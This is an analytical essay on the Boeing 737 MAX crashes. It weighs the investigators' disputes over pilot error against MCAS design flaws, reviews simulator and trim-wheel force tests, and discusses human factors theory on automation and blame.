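EAIB reached similar conclusions in December 2022. Its ten contributing factors appear in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, a news page that quotes the report and the US comments on it at length. All ten concern the aircraft or what Boeing told and taught its customers. According to one, Boeing failed to consider unintended MCAS activation; according to the next, Boeing considered it but left out the accompanying alerts. The certification documents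 support the second version.

### The case against the crews

KNKT compared the actions of the Lion Air 610 crew with their training records. The first officer's records included comments about misidentified checklists and difficulty in handling the aircraft. Lion Air addressed such problems with extra briefing or rehearsal, which KNKT judged ineffective because the same difficulties reappeared on the accident flight. The captain's records included a remark that he needed to improve his crew resource management, which means making good use of available people, equipment and information.

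KNKT also faulted the way the two pilots divided their work. Under Lion Air's manual, the pilot flying handled the radio in an abnormal situation, which left the other pilot free for checklists. On Lion Air 610, the first officer handled both the radio and the checklists, and he made only one of the altitude callouts he was supposed to give the captain. KNKT thought the workload was high before the pilots retracted the flaps, but that a crew should have been able to manage it.

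The KNKT report's most direct evidence about skill is the contrast between the two pilots. The captain kept trimming the nose back up, but the first officer did not trim enough once he had control. KNKT took this as a sign that training or experience had prepared the captain for the task but not the first officer. However, the captain had been countering MCAS for several minutes before he handed over control. He did not tell the first officer that the aircraft needed constant trimming, and Lion Air's procedures did not require him to. The remarks in the first officer's training file are also hard to weigh without knowing how common such remarks are among first officers.

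KNKT also criticised the crew of Lion Air 043, the flight that landed. It called the captain's decision to continue to Jakarta with the stick shaker running and a runaway stabilizer "highly unusual". Boeing's records listed 27 cases since 2001, including Lion Air 043, in which a 737's stick shaker activated during or shortly after takeoff. The crew turned back or diverted in 21 of them and continued to their destination in five. KNKT also found that the captain's incomplete log entry broke Indonesian rules and the airline's own.

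*Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, by the French investigation bureau BEA, focuses its criticism on the crew's actions in the minute or so before MCAS first acted on Ethiopian 302. The crew should have responded to the stick shaker with the memorised stall recovery steps and to the disagreeing airspeeds with the unreliable airspeed checklist. Both procedures require disconnecting the autopilot and the automatic throttle. Instead, the captain repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot, first at about 350 feet, below the airline's 500-foot minimum, and he never disconnected the automatic throttle.

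The BEA saw the early attempt as a possible sign of rapidly growing stress. It also found that the pilots barely discussed the situation, and that the first officer seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. It concluded that excess speed and too little trimming together made the forces on the column and the hand wheel unmanageable.

This criticism identifies an error that made the later problem worse. But the pilots had to recall two procedures within seconds of liftoff, which is a lot to expect. One begins by lowering the nose, and the other sets it at 10 degrees above the horizon. Both require disconnecting the automatic throttle, however, so a crew unsure which to follow would still have done that.

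EAIB offered explanations for most of what BEA criticised. Pilots at Ethiopian Airlines had practised stall recovery as Boeing's training manual recommended, starting with the autopilot on and the automatic throttle off. They had not practised it during a departure flown by hand. The manual also advises crews to use the autopilot as much as they can when something goes wrong, to reduce their workload.

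EAIB also suspected that the wording of Boeing's bulletin may have led the captain to conclude that the autopilot would stop the sensor problem, because the bulletin described the problem as occurring in "manual flight only". Nothing on the voice recording confirms this, but that reading would have been sensible and partly correct, since MCAS could not act while the autopilot was on.

The EAIB explained the crew's handling of thrust in a similar way. The captain's airspeed display showed the aircraft as dangerously slow, and the stick shaker was warning of a stall. Both were strong cues not to reduce power. MCAS first activated within a second of when the automatic throttle should have reduced thrust. The NTSB replied that the crew did not need to understand the fault, because by following the unreliable airspeed checklist they would have disconnected the automatic throttle whatever the cause.

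EAIB's explanations make the crew's actions easier to understand, but they do not show that these actions had no effect. EAIB concedes in its report that trying to engage the autopilot with the stick shaker running was inconsistent with the procedure. By KNKT's definition, a lapse that made the accident more likely is a contributing factor even when it has a good explanation, so EAIB's decision to list no such factor is hard to defend. BEA also argued for including the crew because the flight held safety lessons beyond MCAS. A broken vane can set off a false stall warning just after takeoff whether or not the aircraft has MCAS.

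Investigators also disagreed about how well the airline had prepared its pilots. Ethiopia's regulator, like others, had ordered operators to pass on Boeing's instructions but had not required formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Ethiopian Airlines sent the instructions to its pilots through Logipad, an electronic document system. BEA objected that the airline used only Logipad and so could not tell whether its pilots had read and understood the instructions. The NTSB wanted the report to list the airline's failure to prepare its crews as a contributing factor.

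### Whether the Ethiopian crew could have recovered

The EAIB described the MCAS activation as "unrecoverable". The NTSB answered that the aircraft would have remained controllable if the crew had manually reduced thrust and properly used the electric trim. It proposed adding the crew's failure to do so to the probable cause, alongside the false MCAS commands. The flight data partly resolve this disagreement.

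For the part of the flight before the crew cut power to the trim motor, the evidence favours the NTSB's account. During the captain's nine-second trim input, the stabilizer moved at roughly 0.2 units a second. At that rate, holding the switch for about 11 more seconds would have returned the stabilizer to its position before MCAS first acted, and MCAS could not have interfered while he held it. The EAIB wrote that MCAS "denies trim authority", but it also acknowledged that the pilots stopped trimming "for some unknown reason".

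The input needed was physically easy but very unusual. A pilot would have had to hold the switch for about 20 seconds, whereas EAIB noted that pilots normally press it for two or three. Pilots who later repeated the flight in Boeing's engineering simulator felt it was instinctive to keep trimming until the column force went away, but recognised that this took a longer press than they were used to, according to AeroInside.

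EAIB has a much stronger case about the hand wheel, which was the crew's only way to trim the aircraft once they had cut power to the electric trim. They would have had to turn it about 40 times to bring the aircraft back into trim. In simulator and test-rig trials with a similar problem, EAIB found even one full turn extremely difficult at both 340 and 220 knots. It inferred that the pull on the control column, not the speed, made the wheel so heavy.

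The trials only weakly support that inference. If the load grows with the square of speed, it would be about 40 per cent as large at 220 knots as at 340. The wheel could have needed far less force at the lower speed and still been too heavy to turn. EAIB also cited Boeing's advice to accelerate or decelerate towards the speed at which the aircraft is in trim, but that advice only makes sense if speed affects the load.

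The same trials also weaken the NTSB's case. If the wheel was still nearly immovable at 220 knots, slowing down would not have been enough to save the crew after they had cut electric power to the stabilizer, though it would probably have eased the pull on the column and given them more time. EAIB also reported that a simulator attempt to land with the stabilizer in that position and its power off had failed. Under the FAA directive, crews were to leave the switches at CUTOUT, so a crew that complied while this far out of trim may have had no good way to land.

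The best chance of recovery was to trim fully before using the cutout switches, a step that Boeing's bulletin had left optional. The EAIB complained that Boeing had not properly answered Ethiopian Airlines' questions after the Lion Air crash. The NTSB pointed to Boeing's reply of 3 December 2018, but the passage it quoted repeated the instruction to use the cutout switches and did not mention trimming first.

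According to Aviation Week, the NTSB wrote that proper crew management "per the procedures that existed at the time" would have allowed a recovery. This is true of a crew that disconnected the automatic throttle early and treated an optional note about trim as essential. But a crew could have followed the numbered steps for a runaway stabilizer exactly and still ended up, as the Ethiopian pilots did, with the electric trim off and the stabilizer far out of position.

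EAIB's position is easier to accept as a claim about what pilots could realistically manage. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary on an aviation safety site, reports EAIB's finding that recovery was not achievable without a suitable procedure or training. That claim is more modest and more plausible than "unrecoverable".

### How both criticisms can be true

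It can be true both that a correct response from the pilots would have saved the aircraft and that Boeing should not have designed an aircraft that depended on that response. Much of the argument over pilot error treats these claims as incompatible.

The first claim is about a single flight, so an investigator can test it by working out whether the aircraft would have survived the same failure if the pilots had acted differently. The second claim is about every crew that might face the failure. It depends on how many would respond correctly, and on whether that is enough given that the others may crash.

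Suppose that a correct response always works and that nine crews in ten manage it. The risk of a crash would then be five times the limit of one in a billion flight hours on the more favourable estimate of sensor failures used earlier, and 100 times the limit on KNKT's less favourable estimate. The design would be unacceptable even if investigators correctly found, in every crash, that the crew had failed to take a step that would have saved them.

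Findings of crew error can count as evidence against the design. The mistakes BEA listed show how two licensed airline pilots responded to this failure, and their response differed greatly from what Boeing had assumed. These pilots may have been unusually weak, in which case their mistakes are better evidence about their airline than about the MAX. EAIB answered that the airline had trained both of them according to Boeing's guidelines, but two crashes are too few to establish how typical they were.

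The reports mostly address different questions. The NTSB asked in 2019 whether Boeing's assumptions were sound, and in 2022 whether one crew could have recovered. It could answer no to the first question and yes to the second without contradicting itself. KNKT and EAIB examined different crews, so their conclusions about pilots could also differ without conflicting.

The NTSB's two positions are still hard to reconcile. In 2019 it wrote that the crews "lacked tools to identify the most effective response". In its later comments it argued that checklists are meant to let pilots respond to what they can observe without deeply understanding the system. That argument is close to Boeing's defence of leaving MCAS out of the manual, and it has the same weakness, since the crew must first recognise which checklist to use.

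The real contradictions are between EAIB and its US and French partners. They disagreed about whether the crew could have recovered and whether crew performance belonged among the causes. They also disagreed about why the sensor failed. EAIB attributed the failure to an electrical fault from production, while the US and French investigators attributed it to an impact, most likely with a bird. MCAS would have responded to the false reading the same way in either case.

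### What each body had at stake and what it could see

EAIB answers to Ethiopia's transport ministry, and the state owns Ethiopian Airlines. EAIB's list of causes and contributing factors includes nothing that counts against the airline, the airport or the Ethiopian regulator. This is a reason for caution about what EAIB left out, but it does not make the findings about Boeing wrong, and other investigators support most of them.

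KNKT also had local interests to consider. The airline and the air traffic controllers were Indonesian, and Indonesia's aviation authority had accepted the MAX's certification after meetings at Boeing in April 2017, where the two sides discussed MCAS. KNKT still criticised the crews, the airline and the maintenance work, and four of the seven organisations it made recommendations to were Indonesian. Its willingness to criticise its own country makes its criticism of Boeing more persuasive.

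According to a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, US investigators had access to all the data in the Indonesian investigation and reviewed the draft report. KNKT's final report repeated the NTSB's seven recommendations and added 25 of its own. The two bodies' agreement about Boeing's assumptions is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would have been.

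The NTSB took part in both investigations as the representative of the United States, where the aircraft was designed and built. Its team was advised by Boeing, the FAA and Collins Aerospace, which made the angle-of-attack sensor. Collins also did the analysis that ruled out an internal fault in its own sensor. But the NTSB does not certify aircraft, and in 2019 it publicly criticised both Boeing's assumptions and the FAA guidance behind them.

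BEA's criticism of the crew is especially credible because it had no obvious reason to protect Boeing and its staff knew the data at first hand. BEA is based in France, the home of Boeing's main rival, Airbus, and it became involved because Ethiopia asked it to read the damaged recorders. However, it had worked closely with the NTSB.

Under Annex 13, the country leading an investigation sends a draft to the others taking part, and they normally have 60 days to comment. If they ask, it must append any comments it rejects to the report. BEA and the NTSB began commenting in January 2021, found EAIB's changes inadequate and asked it to append their objections. The published report linked to documents that both agencies said were not the versions they had asked EAIB to include.

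The NTSB then published its comments itself. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that EAIB had not let the board review the final text and called this "unprecedented" (The Jakarta Post, *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report*, 2023). In January 2023, the NTSB sent EAIB further objections, this time to the final report (NTSB, 2023).

The NTSB's longer comments respond to a draft that EAIB later changed. The NTSB disputed the draft's statement that the airspeed and altitude disagreement messages never appeared. In the final report, EAIB acknowledged that they might have appeared while the pilots were looking at the master caution light. BEA said that calculations and simulator sessions had established that both messages came up within seven seconds of the stick shaker. The pilots most probably did not see them.

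BEA, whose laboratory had downloaded the voice recording, complained that EAIB had removed parts of the transcript showing the first officer's difficulties. Readers of the published transcript still cannot judge how much those parts would change their view of the crew.

### The public argument over pilot skill

The argument was public well before the final reports. In September 2019 The New York Times Magazine published *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?* by William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot. He accepted that MCAS was badly designed but argued that the main failure was in airmanship, a pilot's practical mastery of the aircraft.

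Langewiesche's strongest argument is that the remedy was simple. Runaway trim was a familiar danger, every 737 pilot had learned the checklist for it, and two switches within reach would stop it. The crew of Lion Air 043 had used them and landed. Langewiesche also argued that fast-growing airlines were producing pilots who could follow routines and manage automation but had little feel for flying, and that correcting MCAS would not help them when something else failed. BEA later gave this part of his argument some official support in its comments, which described a crew in difficulty before MCAS activated.

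Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines, replied in a letter to the magazine. He agreed that poor training and inexperience were problems worldwide, but argued that they did not excuse a design he called a "death trap". He had flown both accident scenarios in a simulator. In his account, the emergencies began as confusing airspeed and altitude problems, which hid what MCAS was doing, and they did not look like a classic runaway stabilizer.

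Sullenberger is more convincing about recognition. Langewiesche's remedy was simple for anyone who already knew that the stabilizer was the problem, but the Lion Air 043 crew needed almost four minutes to work that out, even with a third pilot helping. Sullenberger's reply is less effective against the narrower charge that the Ethiopian crew left takeoff thrust on while the aircraft went far beyond its maximum operating speed, because pilots can make avoidable mistakes even in an emergency caused by bad design.

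If many airline pilots were as poorly trained as Langewiesche believed, Boeing had even less reason to count on them to respond quickly and correctly.

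## What simulator tests and experiments show about pilot response

Langewiesche and Sullenberger disagreed about what an ordinary crew could do when MCAS trimmed the nose down by mistake. After the crashes, investigators and regulators ran simulator tests that are relevant to that question. The pilots usually knew to expect a problem, so most of the tests are better evidence of how hard the aircraft was to fly than of how soon a crew would work out what was wrong.

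### The Lion Air flights in Boeing's simulator

From 3 to 6 December 2018, five weeks after the first crash, KNKT recreated both Lion Air flights in Boeing's engineering simulator, with representatives of the NTSB, the FAA, Boeing, Lion Air and Indonesia's aviation authority. The team simulated a departure from Jakarta in similar weather, at a takeoff weight of about 64 tonnes, and agreed most of the crew's actions beforehand.

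In the first runs, MCAS worked as Boeing intended, during approaches to a stall. The participants noticed that it behaved much like the ordinary speed trim system with the flaps extended and trimmed at the same rate. This supports KNKT's view that a crew could mistake one for the other.

The team then introduced a false angle-of-attack reading. In one run the crew left the flaps extended, so MCAS could not activate. They still faced the stick shaker and disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, but they completed two checklists and returned to Jakarta without significant difficulty. In another run the false reading was on the side MCAS was not using, and the participants quickly saw which airspeed was wrong. These runs suggest that the alerts alone were manageable, at least for people who expected them.

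With the flaps up and MCAS active, flying became harder. The aircraft stayed controllable as long as the crew countered each activation with the trim switches, and the runaway stabilizer checklist solved the problem. When the crew imitated the end of Lion Air 610 by trimming too briefly, they could not hold altitude by pulling on the column. They also found the recreated radio calls distracting and the unreliable airspeed checklist hard to get through. In a separate test of column forces, the column took a significant pull after one activation. After two full activations with no trimming in between, one participant called it "too heavy".

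The simulator sessions show that the right response worked and that too little trimming led to loss of control. They do not show how many crews would find the right response, because the participants knew the cause and followed a plan. KNKT reported no response times from the sessions.

### How hard the trim wheel was to turn

In July 2019, Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau ran three sessions in a MAX training simulator in Addis Ababa to learn what the first officer in the Ethiopian crash had faced when he tried the hand wheel and said it was not working. The simulator was loaded to match the accident flight. In the first session, the pilots set the thrust and trim that the crew had when they cut power to the trim motor. Two pilots pulling together could raise the nose to between 5 and 10 degrees, but they judged that they could not bear the force for as long as the real crew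 had.

In the next two sessions, one pilot held the aircraft level while the other tried to turn the wheel twice. If one pilot could not move it, both tried. In the hardest runs, the stabilizer was at 2.5 units, close to its position on the accident flight. At 220 knots the pilots could not complete one turn, and at 250 and 300 knots they could not move the wheel at all.

The bureau correctly concluded that the wheel became heavier with a larger mistrim, which is the distance between the stabilizer's position and the position that would balance the aircraft. But the same results show that speed mattered too. The pilots could move the wheel, with great difficulty, at 220 knots with a mistrim of 3.3 units, but could not move it at 300 knots with a mistrim of only 2.8. This further weakens EAIB's inference that speed was not to blame.

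Slowing down would have made each turn of the trim wheel easier, but the pilots would have needed more turns. A slower aircraft needs more nose-up trim, so a stabilizer stuck at 2.5 units is further out of position at low speed. The pilots would have needed 42 turns to balance the aircraft at 300 knots and about 65 at 220.

In the simulator sessions, pilots judged the force by feel. To measure it, the investigators went to Seattle from 16 to 19 December 2019 with representatives of the NTSB, BEA, the FAA and Boeing. They used Boeing's flight controls test rig, which has a working trim wheel with instruments that record the force.

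| Condition | Force on the wheel | What participants noted |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground, in trim | 9.3 pounds | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 pounds | Harder, but possible with one hand |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 pounds | Jerky; the effort affected speech |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30 to 40 pounds | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |
| Accident flight: 340 knots, about 2.5 units out of trim | 42 to 53 pounds (Boeing's calculation) | Not tested |

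The rig could not reproduce the accident because it allowed no more than 1.5 units of mistrim. Boeing's calculated range is still plausible. At 340 knots, 1.5 units of mistrim raised the force from 21 pounds to about 35, or roughly 9 pounds per unit. At that rate, 2.5 units would require about 44 pounds, near the bottom of Boeing's range.

These figures make the first officer's remark easy to understand. Some participants in Seattle were surprised by how hard the wheel was to turn in a milder condition, and they thought 15 turns would be tiring even with the aircraft in trim at that speed. The first officer needed about 40 turns with the aircraft badly out of trim.

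At 340 knots, the trim wheel on the rig was harder to turn than the one in the training simulator, so a pilot who had practised only in the simulator might have expected it to turn more easily. The investigators did not test manual trim in Boeing's engineering simulator, because its wheel was not calibrated for the MAX. If KNKT's team used the same simulator a year earlier, their finding that the runaway checklist solved the problem is less reliable for a crew who had to correct a large mistrim by hand.

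The FAA required its own check of the manual trim wheel before the MAX returned to service. Boeing predicted the forces needed to turn the wheel in a simulator, validated the predictions in flight, and used a mock-up of the wheels to measure how hard pilots could push. FAA pilots also flew tests and found manual trim adequate after the most critical failures in the new safety analysis. That result applies to the redesigned aircraft, whose software limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer out of position.

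### Trials with airline crews

In July 2019, regulators used a simulator to test how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, one of their first attempts to learn how pilots would respond to failures on the modified aircraft. According to a whistleblower, Boeing officials told the test pilots beforehand, "Remember, get right on that pickle switch," meaning the electric trim switch on the control wheel (Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing inappropriately coached FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max* (2020)). The Senate Commerce Committee concluded in December 2020 that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the test.

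If the account is accurate, the test could not show how long a crew would take to respond to a real failure. Crews spend most of that time noticing the problem and deciding what to do. A pilot who already knows which switch to press skips most of this, so the measured time is close to the fastest possible.

In December 2019, after extra training that Boeing proposed, crews from American, United, Southwest and Aeromexico flew several emergencies in a simulator with Boeing's new software. None of them lost the aircraft, but they made extensive errors, according to an FAA letter reported by Claims Journal (2020). They failed to finish emergency checklists related to MCAS. The Air Current's *Pilot procedure confusion adds new complication to 737 Max return* cites a person briefed on the results, who said that more than half of the pilots used the wrong procedures, although all of them recovered.

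The FAA's summary gives a more favourable account of what appear to be the same trials. Each of the four crews had a captain and a first officer, and the FAA considered them a cross-section of the pilots who would fly the MAX. Boeing chose seven scenarios that would be hard to detect or manage, and the FAA accepted them. The scenarios included an angle-of-attack vane reading 40 degrees wrong, a vane breaking off during takeoff, and a flight control computer sending false trim commands. Each crew flew at least four scenarios, without instructions on what to do. European and Canadian specialists observed the trials.

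This design was far more realistic than the KNKT sessions or Boeing's own tests before certification, because the crews had to recognise each failure themselves. They still knew they were in a test, though, and after the first failure they could expect another, which was partly why the organisers limited how many similar scenarios each crew saw.

The FAA concluded that the crews' workload was acceptable, even though they made many procedural errors. An error matters less when the aircraft remains easy to control. With the new software, a crew that chose the wrong checklist could still have time to recover, whereas the old MCAS would have kept trimming while they worked through it. The trials are therefore encouraging about the redesigned aircraft, but they cast doubt on the original assumption that trained pilots would follow the right memorised procedure.

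The FAA also used these trials to judge how dangerous a false stick shaker was. It rated the false alarm "major", citing the airline crews, simulator flights by its own and Boeing's pilots, and the older 737's record. Some foreign regulators wanted crews to be able to silence the stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA then tested that idea with six of its own pilots, who flew 42 test cases over 15.5 hours.

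All six could eventually reach the right breaker, but not while properly strapped in, and doing so took too much attention away from flying. One left his seat and needed a long time to find it. The FAA also found that pulling one nearby breaker by mistake would stop the noise but create other hazards that a crew might not notice. It decided that pulling the breaker was riskier than leaving the noise on. The decision seems reasonable, but four airline crews are a small sample for judging how well pilots in general cope with a continuous false stall warning.

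The regulators' trials also changed the FAA's position on training. In 2019 FAA pilots had compared the older 737 with the MAX in simulators, using an early version of the new software. They flew stalls and other demanding manoeuvres with and without MCAS working, found no difference in handling, and provisionally decided that ground training would be enough. The scenarios the FAA lists for those tests do not include a false activation of MCAS, the failure that occurred in the fatal crashes.

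In September 2020, regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union evaluated the final software, procedures and training at London Gatwick. According to the FAA, they concluded that pilots needed full-flight simulator training before flying the MAX. They also identified three parts of the unreliable airspeed checklist that might need refinement, the FAA (2020) wrote in its return-to-service directive.

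The Southwest pilots' union told the FAA that pilots in a simulator had struggled to recall the steps of the revised runaway stabilizer checklist in order, and asked for fewer memorised steps (Aviación al Día's *Pilots say the FAA must improve its proposal for training* (2020)). That observation is not enough to support the union's claim that errors rise "exponentially" with a checklist's length, but the difficulty the pilots had fits the mistakes crews made in December 2019.

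### Surprise and competing alerts

Controlled experiments help explain why trained pilots make such mistakes. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they regularly practised: a stall, wind shear close to the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots faced each emergency both as presented in training and in a less predictable form. They responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar form, but when the same event came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly among pilots.

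The experiment is directly relevant to Boeing's assumption that crews would follow memorised procedures. Pilots who can perform a procedure on request may never have practised recognising when to use it. Training for a runaway stabilizer has the same weakness if the instructor announces the failure or the pilot knows it is coming next.

Researchers distinguish between startle, a brief reflex to something sudden and intense, and surprise, which occurs when events don't match what a person expects. A stick shaker going off at liftoff could cause both. Surprise can last longer, because the pilot has to find a new explanation for what the aircraft is doing. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman et al., 2017), 20 airline pilots had to recover from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. They had more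 trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

Neither experiment involved MCAS, and a stall requires different actions from a runaway stabilizer. Both probably understate the effect of surprise in service, because pilots in a simulator expect a failure, even if they do not know which one, while a crew on an ordinary departure may have gone years without a serious one.

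Several alerts at once make a problem even harder to recognise. The NTSB drew on a 2005 NASA report by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, which combined research on simultaneous failures with evidence from accidents. Competing alerts can overload a pilot mentally and narrow their attention, so they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. Emergencies also take extra effort because they are stressful and pilots rarely practise managing them.

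An FAA human factors team had raised a similar concern in 1996. It found that on some aircraft the secondary warnings from a major failure were so varied and complex that crews could struggle to identify the primary fault. Boeing therefore had good reason to expect trouble from multiple alerts when it left them out of its simulator tests 16 years later. However, the research shows only that multiple alerts slow a crew's response, not by how many seconds.

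The three-second figure roughly matches how quickly the two Lion Air crews first pulled on the column. The experiments and airline trials do not support using it as the time in which a surprised crew will identify a stabilizer fault and choose the right remedy. They also do not provide a better figure, because KNKT and the FAA described workload and errors in their trials but did not report the spread of response times.

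### Why a few slow crews matter

A faster average response would not have been enough, because some crews could still respond too slowly. Suppose that any crew that takes more than 10 seconds to counter a false activation will crash. If 100 crews all respond in three to five seconds, with an average of four, none of them crash. If 95 crews take 3.5 seconds and five take 13.5, the average is still four seconds, but those five crews crash.

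The next table shows the crash rates that would follow from the two earlier estimates of false activations, one per 20 million flight hours and one per million. The shares of crews that respond too late are illustrative, not measured.

| Share of crews too late (illustrative) | Crashes per billion flight hours, favourable sensor estimate | Crashes per billion flight hours, less favourable estimate |
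|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 in 20 | 2.5 | 50 |

If one crew in 20 responds too late, the design exceeds the limit of one crash per billion flight hours on both estimates. If one crew in 100 responds too late, the share the FAA assumed after the Lion Air crash, the design meets the limit on the favourable estimate but exceeds it by a factor of 10 on the other.

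Small simulator trials cannot reliably show whether all crews would handle a failure or a few would not. If one crew in 20 would fail, four crews chosen at random would all succeed about 81 per cent of the time. Having each crew fly several scenarios helps only a little, because a crew that handles one failure well is likely to handle the next one well.

A single safe landing is even weaker evidence. If half of all crews would have crashed, any one crew would still have had an even chance of landing. In November 2018 the FAA concluded from the data of one such flight, Lion Air 043, that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could resolve it using existing procedures.

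About 149 crews in a row would have to succeed to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one crew in 50 would fail, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than one in 1,000 would. Each crew could be tested only once, because the malfunction would no longer surprise them. A manufacturer is unlikely to run a trial of 3,000 crews for one type of malfunction.

A manufacturer can avoid the need for such a trial by making the outcome depend less on the crew's speed. For the MAX's return to service, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how promptly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

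## Human factors theory on authority, responsibility and hidden automation

By 1983, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had set out the principle that a design should not depend on a person stepping in quickly when something goes wrong. Others later wrote about responsibility and blame. The FAA applied the 1983 principle decades later to the redesigned MAX. Most of the researchers' theories describe a person supervising an automatic system, but the MAX pilots were flying by hand when MCAS acted, so the theories explain some parts of the crashes much better than others.

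### The tasks that automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. An operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both tasks can be harder than the work that was automated.

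Taking over from automation is hard because manual skill fades without use and good decisions depend on knowing what the process has just been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build up that knowledge. Monitoring is also hard because nobody can pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, and someone has to notice when the alarm is wrong.

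Much of this fits the MAX poorly, because the pilots' attention had not drifted. Both Lion Air crews pulled on the column within about three seconds. Bainbridge's point about alarms fits better. On all three flights the stick shaker used the same faulty vane as MCAS, so the alarm seemed to confirm that the nose was too high.

Her argument about time fits this case best. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, a manual response may be good enough. If they have only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. Her example of a very fast failure was a nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft. For failures in between, designers can "buy time" with responses that operators have practised until they need little thought. That requires frequent practice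 on a realistic simulator, and enough understanding of the possible failures to be sure the practice covers them all.

Boeing chose this middle course when it relied on a memorised checklist, but it met neither condition. MAX pilots had not practised a false MCAS activation, and Boeing had not tested one with all the alerts it would set off. A full activation took a little over nine seconds, close to the fast end of Bainbridge's range. In 2012, engineers could have checked whether they met the conditions in her paper, though they could not have learned from it that a faulty vane would trigger MCAS.

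### What a pilot in command needs to know

Charles Billings of NASA applied similar concerns to airliners in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). The US airlines' trade association had complained that the industry had no scientific basis for dividing tasks between machines and pilots. Billings started from the premise that pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight and must therefore remain in command. To command effectively, he argued, they must be involved, adequately informed and able to monitor the automation, which must be predictable enough to monitor.

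The MAX pilots were involved, but nobody had told them about MCAS before the first crash. They could monitor it only by watching the trim wheel turn, which looked much like ordinary speed trim. They could not predict what MCAS would do because they did not know its reset rule.

Billings already knew of accidents in which automation had worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. One was the 1990 crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore. He also thanked specialists at Boeing, including Delmar Fadden, who had offered criticism throughout the writing. At least some people at Boeing therefore knew these principles about 20 years before the company designed MCAS.

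Billings's principles are easier to accept than to apply, because a manufacturer can always claim that pilots have been told enough. Boeing made this claim when it argued that pilots needed only the runaway stabilizer checklist.

### Responsibility without the means to meet it

*Behind Human Error* (David Woods and colleagues, 1994) describes a "double bind" that arises when organisations separate responsibility from authority. People answer for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they think necessary. Whatever they choose, others can call it an error afterwards.

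One of their examples is a nuclear plant whose managers ordered staff to follow every written procedure word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Workers were at fault whether they departed from a procedure or followed one that turned out to be wrong. They coped by quietly "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

The Ethiopian crew faced a similar choice after they cut power to the trim motor and found they could not turn the hand wheel. They could follow their instructions and leave the power off, with no clear way to land, or break the instructions and restore it, which would let MCAS move the trim again.

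KNKT criticised the captain of Lion Air 043 for flying on to Jakarta, although none of his checklists had included an instruction to land sooner.

However, the double bind applies only to the later part of the Ethiopian flight. Before the crew cut power to the electric trim, their instructions did not stop them from reducing thrust or holding the trim switch for longer. BEA and the NTSB based most of their criticism on this period, so the theory does little to counter that criticism.

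In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared the human operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. She argued that when people and machines share control, the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Her analysis of Air France 447 applies to how Boeing assessed MCAS. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it hands over as specified and the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. Boeing's safety case had the same structure. It assumed the crew would respond to a false activation within about three seconds, so a slower crew would appear to have caused the accident.

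Elish's theory explains less well who took the blame for the MAX crashes. Langewiesche and others blamed the pilots, but regulators grounded the aircraft, EAIB named MCAS as the cause and US prosecutors charged Boeing. Elish recognises exceptions such as the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed its software and manufacturer, and she suggests that this was partly because months of inquiry had passed before the public heard about the overdoses. There was no such delay with the MAX. A likelier explanation is that a second crash with the same software made it hard to blame both on weak pilots.

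Forkner, the Boeing technical pilot whose lawyers called him a scapegoat, might fit Elish's idea of a crumple zone, although he was not operating the aircraft and was charged over his own statements. Elish's idea is a good reason to look beyond the nearest person to blame, but it cannot show that a particular criticism of that person is wrong.

### What specialists found when they examined MCAS

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, testified to the House committee in December 2019 for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Endsley (2019) said in *Human Factors & Aviation Safety* that automation is most likely to confuse pilots when it acts without an immediate instruction from them, they have gaps in their knowledge of it, and it gives them weak feedback. MCAS met all three conditions on the Lion Air flights.

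She also pointed out that Boeing had built a more cautious MCAS for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version compared two angle-of-attack sensors and could activate only once, whereas the MAX version used one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

Endsley cited several figures on how pilots respond to emergencies:

- In a NASA study, crews responded correctly to 86 per cent of "textbook" emergencies, for which they had trained thoroughly, but to only 7 per cent of those for which they had not trained.
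- In Boeing's own data on crashes into terrain over 17 years, pilots responded wrongly, slowly or not at all to the ground warning in 26 per cent of cases.
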